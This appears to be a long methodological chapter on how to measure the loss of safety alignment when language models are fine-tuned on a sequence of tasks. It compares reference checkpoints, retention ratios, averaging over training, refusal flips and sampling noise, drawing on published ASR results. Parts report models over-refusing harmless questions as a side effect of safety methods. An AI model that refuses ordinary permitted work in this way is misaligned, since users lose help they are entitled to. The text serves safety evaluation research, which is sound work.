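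The previous checkpoint is still useful for finding when the damage happened. The three steps changed the safe-response rate by −13.3, −7.5 and +15.0 points, which add up to the overall change of −5.8. But a task's effect depends on its place in the training order. In all four runs where code came last, the final step lowered ASR by 2.5 to 15.0 points. When code came first, it raised ASR by 7.1 points in Mistral and 24.6 in Llama-3-8B. An evaluator who saw only the last step of the code-last runs might conclude that training on code makes models safer.

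Comparing with the best checkpoint so far matters when a model has improved along the way. If its safe-response rate goes from 80% to 90% and then to 82%, the model is 2 points above M0 but 8 points below its best checkpoint. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too high, which exaggerates such losses.

Comparing a model with a required level differs from the other comparisons because a model can lose a lot and still pass. In the same task order, Llama's ASR rose from 5.8% to 19.6%, yet its safe-response rate of 80.4% would pass an 80% requirement by one request out of 240. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that don't bring out everything a model can do and for safeguards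 that people find ways around. The code applies to large-scale risks and doesn't set an ASR, but a safety margin can be used here too. With a margin of one percentage point, this Llama model would fail.

### Comparing with the pretrained model

It's tempting to treat the pretrained model as a zero point, with no alignment at all. But pretrained models also refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that they refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused 3% of harmless ones. The share of the added refusals that survives fine-tuning is

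$$\text{share left}=\frac{R_{k,a}-R_{\text{pre},a}}{R_{0,a}-R_{\text{pre},a}}$$

where $R_{\text{pre},a}$ is the pretrained model's score on the alignment test. If a chat model that refused 90% of harmful requests refuses 69% after fine-tuning, it has kept 77% of its refusals. Measured from a pretrained rate of 48%, it has kept only half of what alignment training added.

However, the pretrained score depends heavily on the prompt format. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a co-author reports that the pretrained model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also introduced the assistant as helpful and polite, the model refused all of them, often incompetently. A pretrained score of 100% would put the zero point above the scores of most chat models, making the formula's results meaningless. An evaluator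 who uses this reference should test every model with the same set of prompt formats and report results for more than one.

Bach and colleagues used both the pretrained model and M0 as references to find the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model. They measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible output the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. Their fine-tuned models differed only in whether they had trained on the examples that would change the parameters most or on those in the middle of the range.

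| Model and training examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from M0 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest change | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle of the range | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest change | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle of the range | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both pairs, the less safe model is closer to the pretrained model and further from M0. This fits the view of Bach and colleagues that fine-tuning partly undoes alignment training and lets the model drift back. But the less safe Llama model is still much closer to M0 than to the pretrained model, and its ASR is nearly five times M0's 3.2%. A small distance from M0 in output probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

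### Comparing one version with the next

Companies that update a deployed system often want to know what changed since the last version. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of requests, which the evaluator estimates with a fixed test set, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering or declining. This measure can reveal changes that a difference in rates hides. In the Mistral run above, harmful answers fell from 175 at M2 to 139 at M3, so at least 36 of the 240 outcomes changed. If 50 answers became safe and 14 became harmful, the net drop would still be 36, but 64 outcomes would have changed. Someone should read the 14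 new failures even though the overall rate improved.

As *RADE* points out, a change of outcome isn't necessarily a failure, and the statistic misses changes in an answer's content if its type stays the same. Like any comparison with the previous version, it also measures only the latest step. An evaluator who has saved M0's labels can also compute it between M0 and the current checkpoint without extra testing.

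Comparing a model with its previous version also does not show its level of alignment. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive generations in four model families and reports that the attack success rate rose by 10% for Claude and 8% for GPT, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Yet the Claude models had the lowest expected harmfulness and the Pixtral models the highest. GPT's 8% rise also combines an 18% rise on multimodal prompts with a 4% fall on text-only prompts.

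### Difference or ratio?

After choosing a reference, the evaluator still has to decide whether to subtract its score or divide by it. The retention ratio divides the present score by the reference score. In the runs with code first, German second and science last, subtraction and division disagree about which model lost more:

| Comparison of M3 with M0 | Mistral | Llama-3-8B | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
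| Safe-response rate | 47.9% → 23.8% | 94.2% → 56.7% | |
| Difference | −24.2 points | −37.5 points | Llama |
| Retention ratio | 50% | 60% | Mistral |
| Ratio of ASRs | 1.5 | 7.4 | Llama |

The last two rows are ratios computed from the same answers, but one counts the safe answers and the other the harmful ones. Medical statisticians have argued about a similar choice for decades. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) presents a solution that Sheps, a biostatistician, proposed in 1958. When a treatment helps, the natural denominator is the number of people who would have died without it, because those are the people it acts on. Something harmful, such as smoking, acts on people who would otherwise have survived, so the denominator should be the number of those people instead.

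Fine-tuning that weakens refusal can do harm only on prompts the model used to answer safely. Mistral gave 115 safe answers at M0 and 57 at M3, so it lost half of them. Llama went from 226 to 136, a loss of 40%. The ratio of ASRs doesn't measure the share of safe answers lost, and Llama's ratio of 7.4 is so high mainly because the model gave only 14 harmful answers at M0. Sheps's argument therefore favours the retention ratio of safe responses over the ratio of ASRs.

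The argument assumes that the change harms some cases and helps none. Doctors can't check this directly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but an evaluator can put the same requests to M0 and M3 and count how many answers went from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe. Some of these changes will be due to chance if the models' answers vary between attempts, but the count is still better than an assumption.

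*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) adds that, under certain assumptions about how a harmful treatment works, the survival ratio should stay about the same in groups with different starting risks. The two models fit this fairly well. Averaged over six task orders, the retention ratio was 65% for Mistral and 71% for Llama. The average losses were 16.6 and 27.7 points, and the ratios of ASRs were 1.3 and 5.8. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the retention ratio may be the best of these three measures for comparing models that start at different levels.

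The ratio of ASRs is also preferable when training makes a model safer, for the same reason. Supervised replay lowered Mistral's ASR from 52.1% to 1.0%, which removed 98% of its harmful answers. The retention ratio would be 207%, which makes little sense as a measure of how much the model retained.

Ratios also depend on what the score measures. Bach and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B retained 62.2% of its alignment after training on the examples with the largest effect. This is the ratio of two VISAGE scores, which measure how well safety survives random changes to the parameters. In the same run, ASR rose to nearly nine times its starting value, and the safe-response rate fell from 97.9% to 81.6%, a retention ratio of 83%. They say ASR rose only by a factor of 1.5 to 2 with their own method, but their table shows a rise from 2.1% to 5.8% in Qwen, a factor of 2.8.

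Scores should be divided only if zero on the scale means that none of the measured behavior is left. If a judge grades answers from 1 to 10 and the average falls from 10 to 5.5, the ratio is 55%. If the judge graded the same answers from 0 to 9, the average would fall from 9 to 4.5 and the ratio would be 50%.

The difference is more useful than any ratio for estimating how much more harm a model could do. On 240 requests, Llama gave 90 more harmful answers than before, and Mistral gave 58 more.

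### When M0 is a poor reference

M0 is the right reference for measuring retention, but its behaviour may not be worth preserving. A method that kept Mistral exactly as released would leave it giving harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests. Distillation came close to this, with an average ASR of 46.7%. That gives a retention ratio of 111%, so by this measure the model kept all its alignment and gained some.

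Llama has the opposite problem. At M0 it complied with few harmful requests but refused 72.4% of a set of difficult harmless questions. With distillation it refused 74.9%, so the method preserved the over-refusal along with the safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran one task order on Gemma-2-9B with distillation, where ASR stayed at M0's 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 79.0% to 82.4%.

Supervised replay brought Mistral's ASR down to 1.0% but raised its refusals of the difficult harmless questions from 13.0% to 66.4%, so minimizing ASR can't be the only goal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that the choice of method should depend on how bad harmful answers are relative to unnecessary refusals. A change from M0 can't settle that choice, because it doesn't show which levels are acceptable.

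An evaluator can therefore compare each property with both M0, to measure what the training did, and a required level, to decide whether to release the result. With a requirement of at most 20% ASR, Mistral fails before any fine-tuning, and the developer is responsible rather than the customer. Llama passes at M0 but fails after ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six task orders, so the fine-tuning sequence caused those failures. If the developer has revised the policy since releasing M0, the comparison with M0 should cover only the prompts whose correct answer hasn't changed.

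### Small losses that compound

A company might allow each new version to be slightly worse than the last, for instance by up to 5%. If $\tau$ is the permitted fractional loss per step, every checkpoint satisfies $R_{k,a}\ge(1-\tau)R_{k-1,a}$, and after $k$ steps this guarantees only

$$R_{k,a}\ge(1-\tau)^k R_{0,a}$$

With $\tau=0.05$, the score can fall to 77% of M0's after five steps and to less than half after fourteen without failing a check. To limit the total loss over five steps to 5%, the company would have to allow only about 1% per step, a drop that may be too small to detect. Comparing every checkpoint with M0 is simpler.

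Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give a real example in *SafeAnchor*, which presents a method for protecting safety while a model learns one subject after another. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science, and its safety score, which combines several tests, fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6. No step lost more than about 3%, so all five would pass a 5% check against the previous checkpoint. But the total loss is nearly 11%, and a 5% check against M0 would have failed from the third subject on. Ordinary LoRA training lost 14% in the first step, so either check would have caught it. Checking against the previous checkpoint misses slow losses, which are likely to remain under a fairly good protective method.

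Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug is tested against the last and found not much worse, the drugs can gradually become much less effective. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on sensitivity or specificity if it was better on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost more on one measure than they gained on the other, alternating which one got worse.

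| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, versions slowly worsening (start 78.8%) | Final sensitivity, versions improving and then varying (start 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the versions slowly worsened, comparing only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by more than 7 points. When they improved at first, comparing only with the original did worse, because a version could lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. The rule in the last row, which also controls the number of mistaken approvals, did well in both simulations.

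With a single alignment score, a model that passes a check against the best earlier checkpoint also passes it against all the others. An evaluator who expects sequential fine-tuning only to lower the score can compare with M0 alone. If some rounds include new safety training, the evaluator should also compare with the best checkpoint since M0. Otherwise, later training could erase the improvement without the model failing any check.

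### SafeAnchor's mixed references

*SafeAnchor* uses different references for different purposes. Its stated goal is to keep every checkpoint's safety score within a small tolerance of M0's. After each subject, an alarm compares the refusal rate $s_t$ on 200 harmful requests with M0's rate $s_0$, and it triggers if

$$s_t<(1-\tau)\,s_0,\qquad \tau=0.05$$

The model then gets 200 updates of repair training on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject. If it is still below the threshold, it gets a second round. The reference stays fixed, so losses can't build up unnoticed. In 15 tests (three subjects with five random seeds each), the alarm triggered three times, and one round of repair was enough each time.

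The training itself includes a penalty that uses the previous checkpoint instead:

$$\text{penalty}_k=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in S}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{k-1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $S$ is a set of 500 safety examples, $\pi_{k-1}$ and $\pi_k$ are the output probabilities of the previous checkpoint and the current model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. If the model loses some safety while training on medicine, the reference checkpoint for training on law includes that loss, so the penalty discourages the model from recovering the lost safety as well as from losing more.

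The paper's headline result is that the model retained 93.2% of its original safety. This is the retention ratio after three subjects, with M0 as the reference (85.2 / 91.4). After five subjects the ratio is 89.3%, so papers should always report the length of the sequence with such a result. The method clearly helps, since ordinary LoRA training retained 48% after three subjects.

A loss of 6.8% is larger than the alarm's 5% tolerance, even though every repair succeeded. This seems to be because the alarm tests only refusal, while the headline score also includes truthfulness and bias. Guo, Wu and Yiu obscure this difference in an appendix, where they use M0's combined score to set the alarm line at 0.95 × 91.4 = 86.83. If the alarm had tested the combined score, every run would have ended at 86.83 or higher, and the average couldn't have been 85.2. Truthfulness and bias would each need their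 own alarm, because an alarm protects only the property it tests.

The penalty's moving reference probably accounts for little of the remaining loss, since adding the penalty raised the final safety score by only 1.3 points. Most of the protection came from removing the part of each update that would change the parameters most important for safety. Still, M0 would be a more natural reference for the penalty because it already refused harmful requests. Chaudhry and colleagues also tie their training penalty to the previous checkpoint, but they want to preserve every task learned so far, and M0 hasn't learned any of them. A training method could use M0 as the reference on safety examples and the previous checkpoint on examples from earlier tasks.

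## Reading the whole course of training

Comparing two checkpoints leaves out everything that happened between them, which matters if anyone uses the intermediate versions.

### Averaging a column that nobody trains

Learning curve area (LCA) averages scores over time, but it isn't suited to measuring alignment without changes. A model gets a higher LCA by learning the current task quickly, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to refuse.

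Chaudhry and colleagues tested their models on every task after every batch, although LCA uses only the scores on the current one. An alignment version uses a column that the training doesn't target and follows it through the whole sequence. If $t_k$ is the position of checkpoint $k$, measured in tasks, examples or updates, the average score is

$$\bar R_a=\frac{1}{t_T-t_0}\sum_{k=1}^{T}(t_k-t_{k-1})\,\frac{R_{k-1,a}+R_{k,a}}{2}$$

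Each term averages two neighbouring scores and multiplies that average by the distance between the two tests. This is the trapezoid rule, which approximates the score as a straight line between tests. The average loss relative to M0 is $R_{0,a}-\bar R_a$, or $\bar R_a-R_{0,a}$ for attack success rate (ASR).

If a score falls at a constant rate, its average loss over training is half its final loss, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. An average loss well above half the final loss means that the score fell early, or dipped and partly recovered.

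Bach and colleagues report checkpoint averages as plain means that exclude M0. For Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary fine-tuning, the average ASR was 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. They attribute such large spreads to differences between the four training stages.

### When the endpoint and the average disagree

Two of the Mistral runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado share their first task, so they differ only at M2 and M3. These are their attack success rates, in percent:

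| Order of tasks | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code | 52.1 | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Science, code, German | 52.1 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 65.4 |

With equally spaced checkpoints, the first and last count half as much as the others. For the upper row, the calculation is

$$\frac{\tfrac12(52.1)+65.4+72.9+\tfrac12(57.9)}{3}=64.4$$

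The run that ended with code has a better final score but a worse average and low point. The averages differ by only 2.7 points, and each order had one run, so the difference could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer for Llama-3-8B. Training on German, science and then code ended at 24.6% and averaged about 28% over the sequence. Training on science, code and then German ended slightly worse, at 27.9%, but averaged about 16%.

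Which number to use depends on which checkpoints people will use. If the company releases only M3, no customer ever meets M2, and the final score is the one that counts. If it releases every checkpoint, the average matters, but it should be weighted by use:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{use}}=\sum_{k}w_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all requests that go to checkpoint $k$. The trapezoid rule is unnecessary because a released model doesn't change until the company replaces it. Suppose customers use M1 and M2 for one month each and M3 for ten months, with the same traffic throughout. The weighted ASR for Mistral is then 59.8% if code comes last and 62.7% if German does. The unweighted average ranks the two orders the other way. Ending with code gives the lower weighted rate whenever M3 gets more than about 2.3 times as much use as M2.

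The worst point matters if a single bad release is unacceptable. For a score where higher is better, it is

$$W_a=\min_{1\le k\le T}R_{k,a}$$

and for ASR it is the maximum. A company that released all three Mistral checkpoints in the code-last order would have had one model on the market that gave harmful answers to 175 of 240 requests. Neither the final score nor the average reveals this.

Bach and colleagues also report the largest drop in a single step. On Qwen2.5-7B, backward transfer was almost the same for ordinary fine-tuning (−1.7) and their method (−1.8), but the largest drop was 11.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 points with their method. The 11.8-point drop was in mathematics accuracy, which fell from 67.1% to 55.3% during training on medical questions, then recovered to 64.5% during training on reading comprehension. These are task scores, but the same calculation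 works for refusal.

### Drops between checkpoints

A test at the end of each task can also miss a drop entirely. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every update. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks often fell sharply and then partly or fully recovered before the task ended, a pattern they call the stability gap.

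Scores on old tasks dropped and then recovered in models trained with methods meant to prevent forgetting. With replay, the model still handles the stored examples well when a new task begins, so they produce almost no correction and the first updates come almost entirely from the new task. As the old scores fall, the stored examples produce larger corrections and the model relearns them. Methods that penalize change have the same weakness, because the penalty is zero until something has changed. With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the drop in scores on handwritten digits came within about ten updates, and nothing in the training restored them.

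Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in small networks that learned to balance a pole by trial and error. The networks kept training on all the earlier tasks along with the new one, but with each of the four training algorithms, performance still dropped sharply after at least one change of task. Keeping the old data in training therefore does not always prevent a temporary loss.

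Methods for protecting safety use the same techniques, so they may have the same gap. For example, the penalty in *SafeAnchor* compares the model with the previous checkpoint, so it is zero when each new subject starts. *SafeAnchor* also removes, from the beginning, part of every update, which might prevent a dip. Its published safety scores come from the end of each subject, so they can't show whether a dip occurs earlier.

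### Does safety fall abruptly within a task?

Several results suggest that much of the loss can come early. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 harmless examples whose updates conflicted least with safety training, and ASR still exceeded 52%. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that newly added safety behaviour was lost within 75 LoRA updates on 400 harmless conversations. Each task in the Mistral and Llama runs above took 936 updates, so a loss that fast would happen within the first tenth of a task. However, newly added safety may be easier to remove than a developer's original training, and the test had only 40 harmful prompts.

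The loss isn't always permanent either. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-3B rose early and then fell partway back within 300 updates on some specially constructed datasets.

Bach and colleagues describe a theory that would explain abrupt losses. Earlier researchers shifted the parameters of aligned models in random directions and found that safety barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed, whereas general ability declined gradually. They called the safe region a safety basin. But fine-tuning doesn't move parameters at random, and distance in a random direction isn't equivalent to time in training. The loss of safety can also stop partway, as it did when Llama-3-8B stayed at 30.4% between training on code and training on German.

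The trapezoid rule assumes that scores change in a straight line between tests. The evidence makes that assumption doubtful when the tests are a whole task apart, though it doesn't show that safety always falls abruptly. If nearly all of a 20-point loss happens in the first tenth of a task, the rule gives an average loss of 10 points for that task, but the true average is close to 20.

### How often to test

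De Lange and colleagues measured how much an evaluator misses by testing less often. They trained a network with replay on five pairs of handwritten digits, with about 500 updates per pair, and recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier pair since the network had learned it:

| Updates between tests | Lowest accuracy, averaged over earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% |
| 10 | 77.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% |
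| 1,000 | 91.3% |

Testing every 100 updates missed a drop of about 18 points. In two of five runs on a set of small photographs, testing at the same interval missed a fall to zero accuracy on one task.

Testing a language model after every update would be too slow. In *SafeAnchor*, a safety test of 200 prompts took 4.8 minutes, and training on one subject took 2 hours and 7 minutes for about 938 updates. Testing every 100 updates would add roughly a third to the training time. Since the sharpest changes seem to come early, it makes more sense to test more often then, for example after 10, 30, 100 and 300 updates and at the end. These five tests would add less than a fifth to the training time. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps early in each task and every 250 later. An evaluator can also save a copy of the model and test it on another machine while training continues.

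The formula for the average allows for uneven spacing, whereas a plain mean of the scores would give the first 300 updates far too much weight.

When a model is tested often with few prompts, noise usually makes its lowest score too low. De Lange and colleagues found that the largest drop within 100 consecutive tests on the digits was 20.8 points with the full test set, 21.2 with 1,000 images and 27.8 with 100. Sets of harmful requests often have 200 to 500 prompts, so an evaluator who finds an alarming low point should test that checkpoint again with other prompts before reporting it.

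### Tasks, examples or updates

If every task is the same size, the average is the same whether the horizontal axis is measured in updates or tasks. When sizes differ, an average over updates gives longer tasks more weight, while an average over tasks weights them all equally.

Neither unit predicts the damage reliably. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained both models on 5,000 code examples split into three rounds. Mistral's ASR rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7.1 after a single round of 5,000. The split made little difference for Llama, whose ASR rose by 22.9 points over three rounds and 24.6 after one. These are single runs, but they are a reason to report the number of rounds, examples and updates, whichever of them the evaluator uses for the average.

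Updates are the natural unit for following one run closely. Tasks are often a better unit for comparing methods, because methods can need different numbers of updates for the same data. For example, the replay runs took 1,032 updates per task, compared with 936 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### A slower fall near the floor

The longest course in this literature that reports every step comes from *SafeAnchor*. Guo, Wu and Yiu also ran their five-subject sequence on Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA:

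| Checkpoint | Safety score | Points lost in this step | Share of the previous score lost | Share lost if the floor is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 91.4 | | | |
| After medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14% | 18% |
| After law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21% | 29% |
| After code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29% | 43% |
| After finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25% | 46% |
| After science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 24% | 61% |

The model loses fewer points per step after code, but its score never rises. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu, the losses shrink because even a badly damaged Llama-2 model still refuses about 20% of the harmful requests, which leaves the score little room to fall. The last column divides each loss by the distance that remained above 20. These relative losses grew at every step, so the smaller point losses don't show that the model was stabilizing.

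However, the floor of 20 applies to the refusal rate, and the safety score also includes truthfulness and bias, which may have different floors. Training on finance and science may also do less harm than training on code. The losses of a protective method called SafeGrad shrank from 8.8 points during code to 6.9 and then 6.2, even though its final score was still above 54, far from the floor. Milder subjects probably explain some of the slowing, and the floor much of the rest.

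A floor also distorts comparisons between tasks. Fine-tuning on finance might look harmless if it's tested on a model that has already lost most of its refusals. It's better to measure a task's effect on a model that still refuses often enough for a drop to show.

### Task order

Training a model on the same three tasks in a different order can give a very different final ASR. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the final ASR across the six orders ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral. Random variation between runs was much smaller. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the final ASR was 2.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral, compared with 12.2 and 7.4 across the orders.

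Much of the difference seems to come from the last task. Llama's final ASR averaged 47.7% when science came last, 30.9% when German did and 22.1% when code did. Yet when science came first, it raised ASR to only 10.4%.

Task order mattered much less in *SafeAnchor*. After ordinary fine-tuning on medicine, law and code, the safety score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Refusal makes up a third of that score, so the 4.4-point range could reflect a range of about 13 points in refusal if truthfulness and bias did not change. That is still much less than the 32.5-point range for Llama-3-8B, and the choice of tasks may explain the remaining difference. A protective method can also remove most of the effect of order. With supervised replay and distillation combined, Llama's final ASR was between 0.8% and 2.1% in every order.

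An average over orders should therefore come with its range, such as "33.5%, from 19.6% to 52.1% over six orders". A developer who lets customers choose the order should pay most attention to the upper end.

Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since five tasks can be ordered in 120 ways. Rotating one sequence gives a smaller, balanced set in which each task appears once in every position. For Llama-3-8B, the two possible sets of three rotated orders average 31.9% and 35.2%, both close to the 33.5% average for all six orders. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's main comparison of methods used three orders that put science last twice and German never, and these average 38.3%.

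## Losses that averages hide, and how large a change must be

Two models that each comply with 30% of harmful requests may comply with different ones. Comparing their answers prompt by prompt shows which refusals a model has lost and makes it easier to tell a real change from chance.

### Counting flips instead of subtracting averages

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting question by question. They argue that a model that forgets one US president doesn't make up for it by remembering another. For $N$ questions, let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before and after training, and 0 otherwise. Their two measures are

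$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

$F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is $BT-F$. Harmon and colleagues call $BT$ backward transfer, but it counts only gains, whereas the usual backward transfer metric (BWT) is a net change.

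Their tests are multiple-choice, so some flips are just changes of luck. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. A guess is then wrong $k-1$ times as often as it is right, so a model with average accuracy $\bar a$ got a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. A lucky guess before training followed by a wrong answer after it looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues subtract the expected share of such cases:

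$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answer improves, so $F$ is 10 points. The chance term is $0.20/3\times0.30=0.02$, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues say about 6 for this example, but their formula gives 8. Forgetting can be at most the share of questions the model answered correctly without guessing before fine-tuning, which is $(k\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1)/(k-1)$, or 73.3%.

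The chance term is the same for gains, because a wrong answer followed by a lucky guess is as likely as the reverse. The correction therefore reduces losses and gains by the same amount and doesn't change the net result, unless one of them reaches zero.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using twelve public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. For example, after a small amount of reasoning training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 7.7 points, while one with 32 billion lost 3.9. Some models forgot much more. One with 8 billion parameters, trained on a large set of mathematics problems, lost 28.8 points and gained 4.2.

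Averages would have hidden some of these losses. On questions about ethics, law, safety and common misconceptions, OpenThinker3-7B lost 8.7 points on some questions and gained 7.5 on others, so its average fell by only about a point even though about one answer in six changed. The questions are multiple choice, so they don't show whether the model would refuse a harmful request. A change from a right answer to a wrong one also doesn't always mean lost knowledge, because some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them.

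### Lost and gained refusals

The same count works for harmful requests. Let $y_{k,i}$ be 1 if checkpoint $k$ gives a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 if its answer is safe. Then

$$\text{lost}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{y_{0,i}=0,\ y_{k,i}=1\},\qquad \text{gained}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{y_{0,i}=1,\ y_{k,i}=0\}$$

and the rise in attack success rate (ASR) is the first minus the second.

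Suppose one fine-tuned model answers 14 requests for insulting jokes that M0 refused. Another answers 20 requests for help with poisoning someone that M0 refused, and refuses 6 requests for insulting jokes that M0 answered. Both give 14 more harmful answers than M0, but the second model is far more dangerous, and refusing more jokes doesn't make up for that. An evaluator can sort the requests by severity before training and report losses and gains separately for each level.

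### Flips caused by sampling

Free-text answers can vary by chance even though there are no options to guess among, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. M0 can therefore refuse a request once and comply the next time, without any training in between.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, the label varied across the five runs for 5 to 12% of requests. At temperature 1, it varied for 13 to 24%. Much of the variation at temperature zero probably comes from small numerical differences between runs on the same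 hardware. Some of it comes from the judge, which sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

Merging the three labels into two lowered the share of unstable requests, pooled over all temperatures, from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado probably removed a good deal of noise by leaving out requests for copyrighted text, which were by far the least stable in Llama-3.1-8B.

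Comparing M0 with M3 uses only two answers per request, so it picks up fewer random flips than five runs do. With two possible labels, the chance that a given pair of runs disagrees is 40 to 53% of the chance that five runs show any disagreement. If 10% of requests vary over five runs, about 4 to 5% differ between two runs. That is 10 to 13 of 240 requests, split about evenly between the two directions.

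An evaluator can measure this directly by sampling $K$ answers to every request from M0. If $m_i$ of the answers to request $i$ are harmful, the share of requests expected to flip from safe to harmful between two runs of M0 is

$$\text{noise}_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i\,(K-m_i)}{K(K-1)}$$

Each fraction is the probability that, of two different answers drawn from the $K$, the first is safe and the second is harmful. Suppose M0 gives five harmful answers out of ten to 30 of the 240 requests and never varies on the rest. Each of the 30 contributes 25/90, so about 8 requests should flip from safe to harmful by chance. If M3 has lost 14 refusals, more than half of them could be noise.

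Subtracting this figure from the lost refusals is similar to the correction for guessing. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated tests of the same model generally varied more after fine-tuning, so the correction may subtract too little. It is safer to sample several answers to each request from the fine-tuned model as well, and compare the share that are harmful before and after fine-tuning.

Harmon and colleagues' results also contain sampling noise, because they used a temperature of 0.6. They suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, yet it lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4 after the correction for guessing. These changes give a rough idea of how much noise remains, though smaller models may have more.

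### Biased forgetting

Losses can also fall unevenly on different groups of people. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, introduced a measure for this. If $f_g$ is the drop in accuracy on test items about group $g$, and $f$ is the drop over all items, then

$$\text{biased forgetting}_g=f_g-f$$

A positive value means the model lost more on that group than overall. Researchers usually report the value for the worst-affected group.

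They trained the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then on a capability task, 100 updates each, and averaged the results over three random seeds. One safety task was to label statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not. Another was BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social biases in nine categories, such as age and religion. The capability tasks were science questions and two sets of common-sense questions.

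Forgetting was uneven in every combination. The largest gap between the worst-affected group's loss and the overall loss was 10.09 points, on the toxicity task after the second common-sense set. Overall accuracy fell by 38.05 points there, so the worst-affected group lost about 48. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after all three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were repeatedly among the five worst. On BBQ, age and disability were always among the four worst categories.

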